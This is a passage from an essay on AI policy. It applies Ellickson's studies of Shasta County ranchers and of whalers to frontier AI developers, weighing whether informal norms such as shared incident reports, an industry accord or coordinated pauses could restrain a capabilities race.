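Caring about the future made ranchers more cooperative, but in this example it does the same for AI developers only if a decisive lead is unlikely. Once *q* is above one half, a patient developer has even more reason to race, because it expects to enjoy the lead for longer. The payoffs are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *q*, but the example shows that restraint depends on whether developers believe the race can end in a decisive lead.

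Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the group. Ellickson's hypothesis predicts norms that benefit members, even at others' expense. Suppose a delay would cost five developers $1 billion each and prevent $20 billion of expected harm, of which only $1 billion would fall on the developers. Society would gain $15 billion, but the developers would lose $4 billion, so the hypothesis does not predict a norm of delaying.

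Agreed limits could also hurt the public if competitors hold back together to protect their profits, leaving customers with higher prices or worse products. In their own proposal for limits, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI therefore wants companies to cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. But a limit on how capable models may become is a safety measure that also restricts competition. A norm among developers could be too weak to protect the public from a dangerous model, or so strict that it keeps a useful one from them, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the companies to find the right balance.

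Finally, Ellickson's neighbors already had foundational rules to protect their lives and land. AI developers have these protections too, and governments are adding laws specific to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which would build on recent and pending state laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under California's law and the EU's AI Act, and sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. None of this gives a developer the security that a rancher had. A developer that pauses may fear that a rival will use the time to gain dominant power, and the public may fear this too. A rancher who kept his cattle at home did not have to fear this from his neighbor.

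Voluntary restraint might even delay the laws that would provide such security. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) distinguishes technologies that help companies avoid existing rules from those that help them secure favorable rules in the future. It borrows this distinction from research on file-sharing networks, whose designers wrote software that made copyright law harder to enforce. Technologies that companies present as improving AI safety can do both. The Accord may be open to a similar objection, because Basu described it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. But the Accord's reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter rules, and both Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start. In Shasta County, the neighbors' norms depended on laws against theft and violence and did not replace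 them.

### A developer like Frank Ellis

Frank Ellis is a useful test case because he had land, cattle and hired men and needed little from his neighbors. A developer with its own money, chips, data and customers would be in a similar position. Public criticism might embarrass its leaders, but they could carry on without their rivals' approval.

It would be unfair to assign this role to any current developer on the available evidence. For example, Meta had not voluntarily submitted its models for evaluation, according to SmarterX, but it signed the Accord, and Zuckerberg gave one of the clearest public explanations of the Accord's auditing terms. We would have a better idea after seeing how each company responded to its rivals' criticism over several months.

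Even if all the signatories are sincere, other developers can enter the field. All six signatories are American companies, and in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that models developed around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, would increasingly approach the capabilities of the leading systems. A newcomer with enough money could catch up without having made any promises. Ellis was also a newcomer, and he cared less about his neighbors' opinion than families that had lived in the county for generations.

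Ellis built his three miles of fence only after a county supervisor threatened to support closing the range, and the trouble ended when his banks took the cattle. Governments and investors might also be able to stop an AI developer that ignores its rivals. But the banks acted because Ellis was losing money, not because his cattle were a nuisance. If beef prices had risen as he expected, he could have paid his debts and kept his herds on other people's land. The most dangerous AI developer may be the most successful one, and its investors would have strong reasons to keep funding it. Basu reported that Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. But Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", so some leaders seem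 to worry about pressure from investors.

A government is therefore a more reliable check than creditors on an AI company that behaves like Ellis. But a threat from officials works only as long as they are willing to carry it out. After the supervisors rejected the closure, Ellis had his new fence destroyed.

### Reasons to expect some restraint

The comparison offers some encouragement. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, which makes it easier for them to know one another and to notice which ones have not joined an agreement. Their leaders also seem to care about their reputation for safety, and damaging a neighbor's reputation was the easiest sanction to impose in Shasta County.

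The exchange over perplexity shows how a norm might begin. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and remarked that this was more than Anthropic had done. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why perplexity was a poor measure. Four days later, Kaplan did both, and wrote that he was responding "in kind". His response resembles that of a rancher who returns a favor after others gossip about his manners.

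One exchange in two weeks is not yet a norm, and Kaplan may have planned to publish the figures anyway. The rivals also gave up much less than they would in a long pause. But one company disclosed something against its own interest, others praised it, and a competitor reciprocated, all without a court, a new law or the participation of every company in the world.

Fear of losing control is another reason for restraint, because a dangerous model would threaten its own developer too. Suppose that in the game above, racing is certain to produce a decisive lead, but the winner may then lose control of its AI and earn nothing in any later round. A developer that puts the chance of losing control at one half expects racing to earn it only 2.5 per later round, less than the 3 it gets by going slowly. With *d* at 0.9, racing would gain it 2 now but lose it 4.5 later, so it does better to hold back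 even though nobody could punish it. If it puts the chance at one tenth, it expects racing to earn 4.5 per later round, so it races.

The developer that is least worried is therefore the most likely to race, even if it is wrong about the danger. This makes shared evidence about the dangers especially valuable. OpenAI's disclosures about its own accidents could persuade an overconfident company to slow down in its own interest, without any sanction. They could also lead a company to speed up if it concludes from them that its rivals are further ahead than it thought.

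### Sharing reports and stopping a race

Whether norms could restrain AI developers depends heavily on what the norms would require. Sharing incident reports is the kind of everyday matter that Ellickson had in mind. Suppose a report costs a company $1 million in staff time and embarrassment but saves each of four others $500,000 by helping them avoid the same accident, for a net gain to the group of $1 million. If all five companies produce one report a year, each bears $1 million in costs and saves $2 million thanks to the other four reports. A company that stops reporting saves $1 million, but it loses $2 million if the others stop sending it their reports.

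This arrangement could begin with only a few companies. In this invented example, three companies would each gain just enough from the other two to cover their own costs, and four would each come out $500,000 ahead. Reporting could work like the phone call about a stray cow because contributions are small and frequent, members can exclude someone who gives nothing back, and no single breach is a disaster. The main weakness is that a company can hide an incident nobody else has noticed, so reporting would work better with outside evaluators who can see what happened. The same reasoning applies to methods for testing models, where the Frontier Model Forum has already made progress.

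Stopping a race is much harder, because a pause by one company may achieve little if the others continue. Even developers who all want to stop face a problem like the ranchers' choice about improving their herds. With the same payoffs, a developer should stop only if it sees more than a 75 percent chance that all the others will. Five companies that build advanced models signed the Accord, so each has to consider whether the other four will stop. If those four decide independently, it must be about 93 percent confident that each will stop, because 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. If it is only 80 percent confident in each, the chance that all four will stop is 41 percent, so it keeps going. Every capable developer outside the group lowers the chance further.

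The whalers are a closer precedent for AI developers than the ranchers are. They usually settled who owned a particular whale without a fight, but they never developed a norm that limited how many whales they killed. Similarly, AI developers can benefit from agreeing on common tests and sharing news of accidents, even while their race goes faster than many of them would like.

Still, whalers long believed that whales could not run out, whereas AI developers have discussed the danger in advance, and some have proposed limits. They could make a halt more likely if each promised to stop only when the others did and outside inspectors could verify that they had. No developer would then have to give up its position alone. But an inspector who found a company still training its model would need someone to report to, and that body would need a penalty other than everyone else resuming training.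 Fines, a ban on selling the model or a cutoff of chips could serve. Governments are much better placed to impose these than competitors are, though one country's government could not impose them on developers everywhere.
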